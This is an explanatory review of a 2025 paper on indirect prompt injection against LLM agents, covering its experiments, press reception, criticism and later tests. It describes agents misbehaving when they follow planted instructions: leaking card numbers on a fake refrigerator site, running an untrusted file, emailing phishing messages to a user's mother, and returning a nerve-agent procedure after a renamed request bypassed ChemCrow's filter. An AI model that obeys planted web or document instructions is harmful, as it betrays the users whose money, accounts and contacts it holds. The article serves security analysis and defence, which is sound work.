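# "Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks" (Li et al., 2025)

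## What does the paper argue?

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025) is a computer-security paper by Ang Li, Yin Zhou, Vethavikashini Chithrra Raghuram and Micah Goldblum of Columbia University and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland. An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a document store so that it can act on a user's request. The paper's central claim is that even outsiders with no knowledge of machine learning could already turn agents that read the open web against their users.

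Li et al. posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 12 February 2025. It is a position paper in which they support their thesis with experimental attacks on several agents and close by answering "alternative views to our position". In the experiments, agents gave away card details, ran an untrusted file, sent phishing emails and returned a procedure for making nerve gas.

The February 2025 version seems to be the only one, and no journal or conference seems to have published it. Goldblum (2025) lists it as a preprint in a September CV. Li's personal web page gives a year but no venue for it, though other papers on the page have venues. ML Anthology's *Goldblum, Micah*, an index of 93 conference and workshop papers that runs into 2026, does not include it, though it does include another paper that the CV listed as a preprint.

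### Whose instructions does an agent follow?

Anthropic's Computer Use, released in October 2024 and the main target of Li et al.'s attacks, illustrates how an agent works. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, a developer gives the model, Claude, a task and access to some software. Claude looks at a screenshot, counts how many pixels the cursor has to move, clicks, and then looks at the next screenshot. Whatever is on the screen therefore ends up in the same input as the user's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that LLMs work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If a web page contains an order, the model may carry it out.

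According to Li and colleagues, most research on LLM security deals with a different situation, in which the attacker is the chatbot's own user. This user writes a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to make a model do something its training or operator forbids, such as explain how to build a bomb. Li and colleagues add that what the user obtains this way is often available through an ordinary search engine.

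In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a forum post, web page or document (hereafter "planted content"), without interacting with the agent directly. The agent follows these instructions as if its user had given them, and the victim is the user, for example someone who only wanted help buying a pair of shoes.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, complained in a blog post that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert a model's built-in safety filters, while prompt injection exploits an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text from someone else. Li and colleagues call such distinctions disputed, and they use "jailbreak prompt"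 for the instructions in their own planted content. The term is an odd fit, because one of their examples begins "Complete the form below to receive detailed technical specifications", which could appear on any manufacturer's website and which no safety training would teach a model to refuse. It is an attack only because of who wrote it and where the form sends the data.

### What researchers already knew

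*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023, two years before Li et al.'s paper, and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. The researchers hid instructions in a web page's HTML comments, which visitors do not see but which the chatbot in the browser's sidebar read with the rest of the page. The chatbot then tried to coax a real name out of the user, or announced a free gift card and supplied a phishing link. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in jailbreak text, but the same text worked when it came from a web page. In a mock email client they had built, the researchers got a model to forward the malicious message to contacts in the address book, so that it spread like a worm. They also pointed out that these attacks took little technical skill.

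By 2024 there were test suites such as AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released that June. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It combines 97 ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, and a program then checks the outcome, such as whether money was transferred. The attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) stayed below 25% against the best-performing agents, and fell to 8% when a second model was used to detect injections. Attacks seldom worked when the goal was as sensitive as emailing an authentication code.

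Anthropic named prompt injection as a risk in the post that launched Computer Use as a public beta. It also advised limiting the agent's access to sensitive data, restricting it to the sites it needed and keeping a human in the loop, in guidance Willison quoted on 23 October 2024. Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger put one sentence on a web page asking the computer to download and launch a "Support Tool", an attack described in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*. Claude did so, and the tool gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. Willison called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work".

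Li and colleagues overstate when they write that the machine-learning security community has largely overlooked the danger. Their reference list includes AgentDojo but not Greshake and colleagues. They also cite two "recent security incidents involving deployed agents" as warnings, but neither source mentions an AI agent in its title. Judging by their titles, one is about a ransomware attack on the health insurer UnitedHealth and the other is an alert for users of Fedora Linux.

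Li et al. add a test of the whole attack route on agents that companies had already released. The user makes an ordinary request, and the agent runs a search and finds a post on a trusted platform (a well-known site such as Reddit, whose reputation may lead an agent to accept what strangers post there). The agent then follows the post to the attacker's own site, where it does something harmful. Greshake and colleagues had also attacked a released product, Bing Chat, but it could do little except search and talk. An agent with a card number and an email account can also spend the user's money and email people the user knows.

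### The taxonomy

Li and colleagues classify attacks on agents by the attacker, the objective, the entry point, what the attacker can see, and the attack strategy. The attacker may be a malicious user, who might have an agent post spam, or an outsider who tampers with something the agent depends on. The paper is mostly about outsiders. The objective may be to obtain private data, as when a shopping agent gives a stored card number to a fake shop, or to cause harm in the world. Li and colleagues divide this harm into damage to the user's own system, such as malware, and damage to other people, such as phishing emails that the agent sends from the user's account.

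Entry points are where an agent differs most from a chatbot, and the authors name three:

- **The operational environment** is everything external that the agent deals with, including web pages, outside datasets and images. An attacker can put up a phishing site and wait.
- **Memory** covers databases and the agent's own stored notes. An attacker can slip false documents into a database, or corrupt the notes by feeding the agent misleading information over repeated conversations.
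- **Tools** are functions the agent calls, often ones that another company maintains. Whoever controls such a function can quietly change it so that it returns false data.

The categories of environment and memory overlap. External datasets count as environment and external databases as memory, so a poisoned paper in a chemistry collection could belong to either.

The more an attacker can observe, the more they can improve the attack. In retrieval, an agent fetches documents from a collection and bases its answer on them. An attacker who plants a document in the collection and can see how often it is retrieved can keep rewriting it until it is retrieved more often. An attacker who knows whether a web agent reads pages as HTML or as images can tailor the planted content to match. The authors had neither advantage against the commercial web agents. The products were closed, and the authors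 write that they do not know how the agents work internally.

The taxonomy is serviceable but not very new. Greshake and colleagues had already sorted threats by their effect, from data theft to denial of service, and the survey *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite, had categorised threats to agents. NIST, the US standards body, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) a month after the paper, with a similar scheme. According to the OECD's summary, it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and covers indirect prompt injection and agents. In their abstract, Li and colleagues also list a sixth heading, the inherent vulnerabilities of agent pipelines, but they give it no section of its own. The taxonomy is most useful for placing the experiments, nearly all of which involve an outsider who gets in through the web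 or a document collection, sees little of the system, and can use only plain text.

### Hand-written text against optimised text

The claim that an attacker needs no expertise depends on the last heading, strategy. Much jailbreak research uses optimisation. In a well-known method from 2023, an algorithm searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, maximises the probability of a chosen harmful answer. The search uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output shifts when the input changes slightly. Computing them requires the model's weights, which companies that sell closed agents do not release.

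An attacker without access to a model's gradients can optimise an attack string in two other ways, but Li and colleagues expect both to work badly on agents. The first is to call the model a very large number of times and keep whatever works. But an outsider who leaves a post on a forum may never learn what the agents that read it did, and without that feedback the algorithm can't improve the string. The second is to optimise the string on a different model and hope that it transfers. Transfer works best when the two models behave alike, and a commercial agent has many parts that the attacker knows nothing about.

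Li et al. found that handwritten prompts were enough for their attacks. They also had to register a domain, build a convincing product site and get Google to index it. Online fraudsters have had the skills to do this for decades, so they could carry out such attacks without expertise in machine learning.

Li and colleagues' doubts about optimisation hold better for closed products than for agents in general. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), which appeared a month later, optimised strings raised the attack success rate against an agent built on a small open model from about 6% to 56%. The test covered only 16 cases from AgentDojo, where longer texts made the optimisation harder than on a simpler benchmark. Li and colleagues left automated attacks on agents to future work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic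 Environments* (2026) studies these attacks, again with AgentDojo, which by then offered over 900 combinations of user task and attack.

### The card number and the output filter

Li and colleagues also argue that a defence designed for chatbots will fail on agents. The defence uses a second model, the guard, to check only the main model's answer for harmful content. Because the guard doesn't receive the prompt, a jailbreak prompt cannot work on it unless the attacker gets the main model to repeat one in its answer. This is sensible for a chatbot, because an answer that gives instructions for a bomb is harmful whatever the question was.

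An agent's output is often an action, and whether it does harm depends on where the agent takes it. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy shoes, and it types the user's card number into a payment form. That is what the user wanted if the site is a real shop, but it gives the card number to a thief if the site is a scam. A guard that checks only the digits can't distinguish the two cases, so it must either block both, which stops the agent from shopping, or allow both, which lets the theft happen. A more sophisticated guard that checks only the digits would have the same problem, because they don't show where the agent is entering them.

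Showing the guard the context to fix this would also expose it to the attacker's page, removing the protection that made it attractive. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided LLM judges in AgentDojo for a related reason: an injection good enough to take over the agent might take over the judge too. Li and colleagues do not take the argument this far. They conclude that the main model has to recognise safe and unsafe settings for itself, much as practised internet users do, with access controls around it. Some of the context is also outside the attacker's control. An ordinary program can check a site's address without reading the page, and Li and colleagues recommend a check of this kind.

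The argument covers outputs that are harmful only in some contexts, such as a card number, an email asking for money or a command to run an installer. It does not cover a recipe for nerve gas, which is dangerous in any context. If a filter misses such a recipe, the more likely reason is that the recipe uses a chemical name the filter does not detect.

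## What did the experiments do, and what did they show?

Li and colleagues attacked two web agents, Computer Use and MultiOn, and two research tools, PaperQA and ChemCrow. MultiOn was a commercial agent that worked through a Chrome extension. PaperQA answers questions from collections of scientific papers, and ChemCrow plans chemical syntheses. Computer Use did what the attacker wanted in all 30 trials that began at a planted Reddit post, but the paper doesn't report how often an agent would reach the post.

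### A refrigerator that did not exist

The web attacks all follow the route described earlier, from a search to a planted Reddit post and then to the attacker's website. The post tells the agent to follow a link to the website, which contains the harmful instructions. Li and colleagues use a separate website, although the attacker could put everything in the post, because Reddit is less likely to detect and ban a post without harmful instructions. They also expect agents coming from Reddit to find the site more credible.

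For the first attack, the researchers invented an "AI-Enhanced German Refrigerator" with a brand name, specifications and a website with a privacy notice. A form on the site asked for card details in return for the product's documentation. The simplest of their Reddit posts was an instruction with a link, and the most elaborate were illustrated advertisements in a dedicated "AI Fridge" community. They chose an obscure product so that a search would find their posts and they would not have to flood busy pages that real shoppers read. They did not save anything the agents typed into the form.

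In the second attack, the bait was a VPN client, a program that routes a user's internet traffic through another server. This time the researchers made the website look suspicious to see whether the agent would notice. The attack succeeded if the agent downloaded and ran the file.

The third attack used the user's email account. The planted content presented the job as an urgent email-writing task and supplied a finished message addressed to the user's mother. One version asked her to send money to an account on the payment app Venmo, and the other asked her to send card details to the attacker's phone. The agent looked for "Mom" in the user's Gmail contacts and sent the message from the user's address.

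| What Computer Use did | Where it started | Trials | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave away card details | Reddit post | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| Gave away card details | Direct link to the attacker's site | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Downloaded and ran the file | Reddit post | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| Sent the phishing email | Reddit post | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |

The last column gives ranges calculated from the counts with the standard exact method for proportions. If an agent fell for an attack 69% of the time, about one in 40 sets of ten trials would still be all successes (0.69^10 ≈ 0.025), so ten successes out of ten can't rule out a true rate of 70%. The researchers tried each phishing message only five times, so the lower limit for either message alone is about 48%. Users would still be at risk at these lower limits, because a fraudster can make money from an attack that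 works far less often.

A larger limitation is that all ten card trials used the same post and website. The trials show that one agent consistently fell for one attack, but not how it would have responded to a variety of attacks.

Li and colleagues compared several posts that carried the same link but differed in their instructions, images and community names. The most effective was a plain post with no images that told the agent to visit the site and gave hardly any reason. The paper gives no success rates for the different versions, so we don't know how much better it worked. One possible explanation is that an agent partway through a task may only need to read the next step, while a person has to believe the refrigerator is real before typing in a card number.

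Computer Use was not very good at using computers: Anthropic reported a score of 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. The attacks could still get perfect scores because they required little more than following links, filling in fields and clicking a download button. The attacker also designs the page, and can make it as easy to use as the agent needs.

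### Was it Reddit or the instruction?

When the researchers gave Computer Use the link to the refrigerator site directly, it never revealed the card details. They conclude that the attack depends on "the implicit trust agents place in established platforms". The starting point clearly mattered, because if it had made no difference, a split as extreme as ten to zero would occur by chance about once in 90,000 experiments.

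However, the direct link removed both Reddit and the post's instruction to go to the site and complete the user's request there. Without that instruction, an agent has less reason to give an unfamiliar site a card number in exchange for a brochure.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by testing the same post on an unknown blog and the bare link on Reddit with no instruction, but the paper reports neither test. Its comparison of posts slightly supports the instruction as the cause, since the most effective posts contained almost nothing else. But all the posts compared were on Reddit, so the comparison can't show how much the platform contributed.

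In Rehberger's demonstration from October 2024, Claude went straight to a malicious page, with no trusted platform on the way, and still ran the file. Some attacks on the same product therefore worked without Reddit, but a single demonstration with a different goal doesn't explain the refusals at the refrigerator site. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger's first attempts failed because Claude objected to untrusted addresses when the page's instructions were to download the file with typed commands. Claude complied once the instructions were to use the browser instead. Different wording on the refrigerator site might likewise have changed the result of the direct-link trials.

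If the attack works because of Reddit's reputation, developers could defend against it by teaching the agent to treat forum posts with suspicion. If it works because of the instruction, that would not be enough, because any page the agent reads along the way could serve the attacker equally well.

### How likely is an agent to reach the post?

The chance that an attack harms a given user is the chance that the agent reaches the planted post multiplied by the chance that it then obeys the post. The trials measured how often agents obeyed once they had reached the post. Li and colleagues say they also tested the complete attack, starting with the search, but they give no success rate for it.

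The researchers invented the refrigerator, so their post had almost no competition in the search results. Someone who asks an agent to find a popular pair of shoes will get results from shops, reviewers and years of forum threads, and Reddit's moderators may delete a planted post before any agent sees it. If one such request in 1,000 led to the post, an attack that always worked from there would succeed against one user in 1,000. The researchers argue that a determined attacker could plant many posts on busy pages. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how likely an agent is to reach such a post, with good reason, since real people would have found the posts too.

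Li and colleagues' tests were closer to real use than much other work, because they used live Reddit posts, a registered domain and Google's actual index. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang et al., 2025) notes that many evaluations of web agents rely on mock-up websites and warns that the results could be misleading.

### Where were the secrets?

The researchers put the user's private data in Computer Use's system prompt, which is text that a developer supplies and the model receives along with the user's request. They did the same with the login details for the phishing trials. The agent therefore already had the card number when it reached the form, and did not have to search for it or break into anything.

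Developers had a practical reason to choose this arrangement. Anthropic's *Computer use* documentation page, in a version later than the paper, tells developers to put a username and password in the prompt if Claude needs to log in. The same passage warns that logging in makes the consequences of prompt injection worse, and the arrangement went against Anthropic's advice at launch to limit the agent's access to sensitive data. The paper's introduction describes the phishing attack differently, as one that works when the user's browser is already logged in to email, but the researchers' account of the experiment says that Computer Use did not allow this.

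In the download test, Computer Use ran on Linux inside Docker, software that keeps programs in a container separate from the rest of the machine. Anthropic's reference version uses a container for this isolation. A malicious program could have done damage inside the container, but it would have needed a further step to take over the user's own computer. A container doesn't protect a card number in this way, because the agent itself sends the number out through a web form.

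### Which products did they test?

The paper doesn't state which version of Claude it tested, but it was probably the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper cites Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), which launched computer use with that model. If so, the attacks succeeded despite some training to resist them. The model documentation that Willison quoted in October 2024 says that Anthropic had built test sets of prompt injections and trained this model on adversarial interactions.

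Computer Use was commercial in that developers paid to use it, but it was still an early product. Anthropic called it experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and encouraged developers to start with low-risk tasks. In these trials, the agent handled a card number and a Gmail account on the open web, which was not low-risk. Anthropic had also recommended keeping a human in the loop for sensitive steps, but the paper does not describe a user approving the agent's steps.

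There is much less evidence on MultiOn, because the company reorganised and disabled the product before Li and colleagues began recording success rates. In a footnote, they say that several early attacks on it succeeded and that they found it "extremely vulnerable". They also report that in earlier tests MultiOn reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF, which is a weaker result than running a program.

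The paper's introduction nonetheless lists both MultiOn and Computer Use for all three web attacks, which it groups under attacks with a high success rate. For phishing, this conflicts with the body of the paper, which says MultiOn's service was disabled when the researchers tested those attacks, so they used Computer Use instead. The recorded rates for web agents therefore all come from Computer Use.

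MultiOn illustrates a danger that the Computer Use trials could not. According to the paper, it could keep a card number in long-term memory after a purchase, and users couldn't see what the memory contained. A user might enter a card number for one purchase and have it stolen during an unrelated task weeks later. The browser extension would also have given an attacker access to an email account without any login details in the prompt.

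### One bad document among 10,000

The experiments on research agents replaced the forum post with a scientific document. Li and colleagues assembled a synthetic collection of more than 10,000 documents containing chemical recipes, and added one presented as the best method for making a well-known chemical, but with harmful changes to the procedure. Several other documents gave standard recipes for the same chemical. When the researchers asked PaperQA for the best method, it retrieved the planted document in all 100 trials.

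With 100 trials, the lower end of the 95% range is about 96%, so the retrieval result is statistically much firmer than the web results. It is also less surprising, because the question asked for the best method and the planted document was described in its own text as the best. A search that ranks passages by their similarity to the question will tend to rank such a document highly. The paper also says that PaperQA chose the planted document whenever it "was asked how to synthesize a particular chemical", which is a broader claim than the trials support. It gives no separate result for a neutral question without the word "best".

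An agent that retrieves a document may also not repeat what it contains. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe PaperQA2, the version that Li and colleagues cite. It searches for papers, divides them into passages, then ranks the passages by similarity to the question. A language model summarises the top passages and scores their relevance, and only the best summaries go into the prompt for the final answer. On a set of biology questions, PaperQA2 used about 14 or 15 papers per question. A paper can be dropped at any stage, so Skarlinski and colleagues measured how often the right paper remained after each one.

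Li and colleagues give a count for retrieval but don't report how often PaperQA's final answer included the harmful changes. An answer might have copied them, mixed them with the standard recipes or left them out. PaperQA2 also adds details such as a paper's journal and citation count to the summaries. In a real collection, these details might count against a new and uncited paper, though the experiment did not test that.

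### The nerve agent under another name

ChemCrow connects the language model GPT-4 to 18 tools for chemistry work, including a literature search that runs on PaperQA's code (Bran, Cox et al., 2023, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*). That shared code may explain a discrepancy in Li and colleagues' paper. In the introduction, they say they placed a malicious arXiv paper in ChemCrow's database, but the 100 retrieval trials used PaperQA and the synthetic collection.

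The main ChemCrow experiment tested its safeguard. When a user asked how to make a nerve agent, using its usual name, ChemCrow blocked the request. When the researchers used another name for the same substance, ChemCrow returned a step-by-step procedure. Li and colleagues say this happened in every trial, but they don't say how many trials they ran.

Li and colleagues explain the failure by saying that such safeguards look for particular names. Bran and colleagues describe a sturdier check that uses a substance's registry number, which stays the same whatever the substance is called. Their tool compares this number against international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. ChemCrow is supposed to run the check automatically whenever someone asks for a synthesis, and to stop if it finds a match. Changing the name should not defeat this check, provided the software finds the right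 number.

Either some part of that process failed, or the researchers' copy of ChemCrow worked differently. The public version has only 12 of the 18 tools and, according to its download page, PyPI's *ChemCrow*, will not reproduce the results in Bran and colleagues' paper. Li and colleagues do not say which version they used. Their result shows that the copy they tested was unsafe, but not that matching names was the reason.

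In the safeguard test, the person typing the request wanted the nerve agent, and no outsider had planted anything. The paper says such malicious users are not its main concern. In an outsider's attack, a chemist asks how to make an ordinary medicine and receives a procedure for a nerve agent instead. The paper gives an example of this attack but reports no separate success rate for it.

The danger with a malicious user is that they gain information the tool should have withheld. An outsider who plants a procedure already has that information, and the danger is instead that a chemist will follow the procedure without recognising the ingredients or the product. Disguising a procedure well enough to fool a chemist would take some knowledge of chemistry, although Li and colleagues write that these attacks require no expertise in the subject.

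PaperQA and ChemCrow are research software rather than the commercial agents of the paper's title, and they produced only text in these tests. The researchers do not report that a chemist checked whether the procedures would work. They warn that an agent connected to laboratory equipment could make toxic substances at scale, but they did not test one. Bran and colleagues had connected ChemCrow to a robotic laboratory, where it made an insect repellent and three catalysts. Their tool prompts the user for permission before it starts a synthesis, which would stop a robot from acting entirely on its own. But a user who believed the procedure was for a medicine might well give permission.

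## How was the paper received, and are the criticisms fair?

Three technology outlets covered the paper in 2025, and each made its findings look broader than they were. The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer complained that ordinary precautions would have stopped the attacks. He was largely right about the card theft but less so about the other attacks, and he overlooked the precautions the paper recommends.

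### What the press reported

DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, covered the paper in June 2025 in *Phishing for Agents*, an article in its newsletter The Batch. According to the article, each agent gave away card details in 10 of 10 trials and sent a phishing email asking for money in 10 of 10. Li and colleagues recorded those rates only for Computer Use, and half of its emails asked for card details rather than money. The confusion about the agents probably comes from the paper's introduction, which names MultiOn alongside Computer Use for both attacks.

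The Batch also describes the attack with Air Jordan shoes as the bait. Li and colleagues mention the shoes as something a user might ask for, but the card trials they describe used the invented refrigerator. Readers could think the researchers had tested agents on an everyday search.

The German technology site heise made a plainer mistake in *Credit card data and phishing emails*, which calls ChemCrow Anthropic's scientific agent and says that the researchers tested "various Anthropic agents". Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow on OpenAI's GPT-4. The article also never mentions MultiOn, so the problem looks like Anthropic's alone. But it does point out that the chemistry attack produced only written instructions.

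The Decoder's *AI agents can be easily tricked into doing stupid things, study says* reports that the refrigerator site contained "hidden jailbreak prompts". The prompt that Li and colleagues quote from the site is an ordinary invitation to fill in a form, and they don't describe it as hidden. Computer Use worked from screenshots, so it probably wouldn't have received text that didn't appear on the screen. Developers can defend against hidden prompts by stripping invisible text from a page, but this doesn't protect against prompts that human visitors can also read.

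Neither The Decoder nor heise mentions the direct-link trials, in which Computer Use never gave up the card details. The Decoder reports that agents visit the site and hand over the data in all ten attempts. Without the direct-link trials, this misleadingly implies that a visit is enough. Readers of either article would also have no reason to ask whether the attack depended on Reddit, the post's instruction or both.

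The Decoder used the figure again in 2026, in *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, an article about *AI Agent Traps* by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues. That paper classifies attacks by the part of an agent's operation they target. The Decoder adds that agents in the Columbia and Maryland study gave away data such as card numbers "in 10 out of 10 tries", but doesn't explain that all ten tries used one early product and one Reddit post. Franklin and colleagues do not cite Li et al., so The Decoder made the connection itself.

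### Would basic security have stopped the attacks?

The most detailed criticism seems to be *Basic Security Defeats 'Sophisticated' LLM Agent Attacks*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog. Judging by the posts around it, it dates from about late February 2025. The post has no byline, but Ottenheimer (2001) described the blog as "always my personal space written by me". He is president of the security firm flyingpenguin and has over three decades' experience in the field.

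Ottenheimer focuses on the card theft. He argues that an agent should first check whether the refrigerator's maker exists, then pay only through processors and shops on an allow list, which is a list of the only sites or actions an agent may use without asking. If both checks failed, he says, the kind of fraud monitoring that card companies have used for decades would flag a strange purchase. He accuses the researchers of presuming "the complete absence of standard security practices in any real-world deployment" and of failing even to acknowledge such protections.

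The last charge is wrong. Li and colleagues tell developers to keep allow lists of trusted domains, validate web addresses so that an attacker can't redirect the agent, and ask the user before the agent opens a new domain or downloads a file. They also recommend isolating the agent's memory and tools, requiring separate authentication for sensitive operations, and logging the agent's actions for auditing. Ottenheimer also says they present the attack as "a sophisticated chain of deception", but they call their attacks trivial to implement and put "Simple" in the title.

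However, the researchers did not test any of these defences. The agents in their experiments acted without effective checks of this kind, so the trials can't show how much the checks would have helped. How the attacks worked gives some indication:

| Attack | Allow list of sites | Asking the user first | Card fraud monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card details typed into a form | Blocks it, because the form was on a new domain | Blocks it if the user questions the unfamiliar site | Misses the leak, but may catch the thief's purchases |
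| Untrusted file | Blocks the download site | Blocks it if the user refuses the file | No effect |
| Phishing email | Blocks the attacker's site, but not the same instructions on Reddit | Blocks it if the user reads the email first | Little effect, because the user's mother would be the one paying |
| Altered recipe | No effect if the document is in a trusted collection | Little effect, because the user asked for a recipe | No effect |

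Checking the manufacturer would have worked only because the researchers had made up a fake one. A thief could advertise a real shoe instead. Ottenheimer also wants payment sites to have proper certificates and established histories. A certificate is weak protection because it shows only that the agent has reached the address it asked for, and a fraudster can get one for a fraudulent address, whereas a long trading history is much harder to fake.

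His best point is about the payment allow list. If ordinary software had let the agent enter card numbers only at listed shops, the refrigerator site wouldn't have received any, whatever instructions the model had read. A company that uses such a list can't conclude from the paper that its agent will leak card numbers to a new domain.

But Ottenheimer goes too far when he says that "any competent implementation" would have had such limits. MultiOn had been a commercial product, and the researchers found it extremely vulnerable. Anthropic recommended restrictions for Computer Use but left developers to apply them. The paper is about the agents that companies were offering, and their lack of enforced limits was part of the problem.

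Ottenheimer asks whether the researchers would also warn that hiring a maid exposes a home to anyone in town because the doors aren't locked. His answer is to lock the door and give the maid a key. But in these attacks, the agent is the maid, and a stranger persuades it to open the door with the key it already has. Franklin and colleagues call attacks that steal data this way a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it legitimately has.

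He would have preferred a study of subtler weaknesses, including attacks on "communications that mix data and control channels", though indirect prompt injection is itself such an attack.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, was much less confident in existing defences. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), he wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He and Ottenheimer can both be right. An agent that obeys a planted post is insecure by Schneier's standard, but a thief still can't use it to get a card number if it can send the number only to a few known shops.

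### What does an allow list cost?

An allow list limits an agent to pre-approved sites, which is awkward for an agent meant to search the open web. A user looking for rare shoes may need a small shop that no list includes. Li and colleagues propose that the agent ask before opening each new domain, but a thorough search could then interrupt the user a dozen times. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without much thought. According to The Decoder, Franklin and colleagues include this approval fatigue among the human weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

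Ottenheimer's proposal limits the agent less because it restricts payments rather than reading. The agent could compare products anywhere and would need permission only to pay an unfamiliar shop. The same approach could cover other risky actions, such as running a file or sending an email. But the user would have to read each email before approving it, which would make the agent somewhat less convenient.

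Lists of approved domains are also weak against attacks that begin on a trusted platform. A shopping agent's list would probably include Reddit, and a research agent's would include arXiv, and strangers can post on both. An attacker with an account on an approved site can also use it to receive stolen data. Willison reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Cowork had leaked files even though its default settings allowed outgoing traffic only to listed domains.

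The Decoder concluded in 2026 that the only real way to manage the risk was to restrict agents through stricter access rules, fewer tools and more human approval. Such limits may barely reduce the usefulness of a company's internal assistant, which needs a few known systems, but they are a much bigger drawback for an agent whose selling point is that it can use any website unattended.

### Three objections the authors answer

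Li and colleagues also respond to three objections that they raise themselves. One is that stolen card numbers matter little compared with the danger that someone could get a future model to design a weapon capable of killing millions. They reply that attacks on agents are already realistic and could badly damage cybersecurity and privacy as more software includes agents. They add that researchers can work on both problems, and that solving one may help with the other.

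That doesn't settle how to divide a limited number of researchers between the two. The case for assigning them to agents depends on how common the attacks could become, since many small thefts can add up to a large loss. The experiments don't estimate how common they could be.

Another objection is that the flaws affect language models in general. Even a chatbot that isn't an agent can reveal private information from its training data. Li and colleagues answer that an agent's databases and memory make private data easier to steal, and that an agent can do more damage because it can send emails or move money. They also point out that these components allow defences, such as access controls, that a model on its own can't have.

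The objection is partly right about the cause, because the model fails to separate instructions from data. But the model can't spend money until someone connects it to a payment form. The reply also supports Ottenheimer's argument, because if access controls around the model can be strong, some of the failures in the experiments came partly from missing controls.

The last objection is that people fall for phishing too, yet still find email and the internet worth using. Li and colleagues respond that their attacks reliably fooled agents but most people would easily recognise them, and that attackers could automate them at scale. The Decoder agreed that "any human could see" through the refrigerator attack. But the paper reports no test on people, and the researchers deliberately made that website look convincing. The comparison with people is more persuasive for the VPN download, where they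 made the site look suspicious and Computer Use still ran the file.

The Batch drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same comparison. It argued that programming agents to resist phishing seems easier than training most people to do so, and that agents will make online interactions safer in the long term. This doesn't contradict the paper, which is about agents as they were in early 2025.

Both arguments depend on many users sharing the same model. Franklin and colleagues expect agents with similar training or design to respond to the same situation in similar ways. A post that fools one copy of an agent may therefore fool thousands, which is why automated attacks are worrying. A successful fix could also protect thousands of users at once, whereas people have to learn about a new scam one by one. The Batch offers no evidence that such a fix exists, and a fix for one wording of an attack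 may fail against another.

Li and colleagues call for automated red teaming, in which software searches for attacks that work, to find these failures before attackers do. They call their own attacks trivial, but testing agents by hand still takes a long time because a developer has to look for as many working attacks as possible, while an attacker needs only one.

### Citations, repeat experiments and replies

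The paper's influence on later research is unclear. Franklin and colleagues cover many of the same topics and cite Greshake and colleagues several times, but they do not cite Li et al.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiments. The software-testing company promptfoo lists the paper in a catalogue of attacks and notes that "independent reproduction is not documented". An exact replication would be difficult because MultiOn disabled its product and the paper doesn't identify the version of Claude behind Computer Use.

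Li and colleagues do not say whether they warned Anthropic or MultiOn before publishing. Security researchers often warn a company first so that it has time to fix the flaw. A warning might have changed little at Anthropic, which had already named the risk at launch.

Neither company seems to have replied publicly to the paper. Anthropic did later stop Claude's web-fetching tool from following links that it found in the pages it fetched, after a different attack that Willison described in July 2026. In that attack, a malicious site offered the tool a series of links and used them to extract the user's name, home city and employer. The Reddit attacks also needed the agent to follow a link from one page to another, but Computer Use did so by clicking in an ordinary browser, which this change did not cover.

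## Do such attacks still work on the agents of 2026?

In recent tests, agents browsing the web almost always ignored plain, handwritten instructions like those Li and colleagues planted. Attackers still succeeded when they could revise their text over many attempts or disguise it as ordinary help. None of these tests repeated the paper's attacks. An exact repeat is no longer possible because Anthropic has retired the Claude 3.x models, probably including the one Computer Use ran on.

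### Plain instructions in a browser

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested handwritten attacks planted on eight mock websites, including a shop, a bank and a forum. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded in 0 of 140 trials on multi-step tasks, with a 95% upper limit of 2.6% on the true rate. These results exclude a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment, including two trials that had been counted as successful attacks.

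Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its system prompt told it to follow any instructions it saw on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training and suggests that handwritten attacks now look much like the examples that developers train models to reject.

Attacks through screenshots, which Computer Use also relied on, were less successful in a smaller test. When the malicious text was part of the page's content, the agents began to do what the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 trials, although login pages in the test environment limited how far the agents got in most of these.

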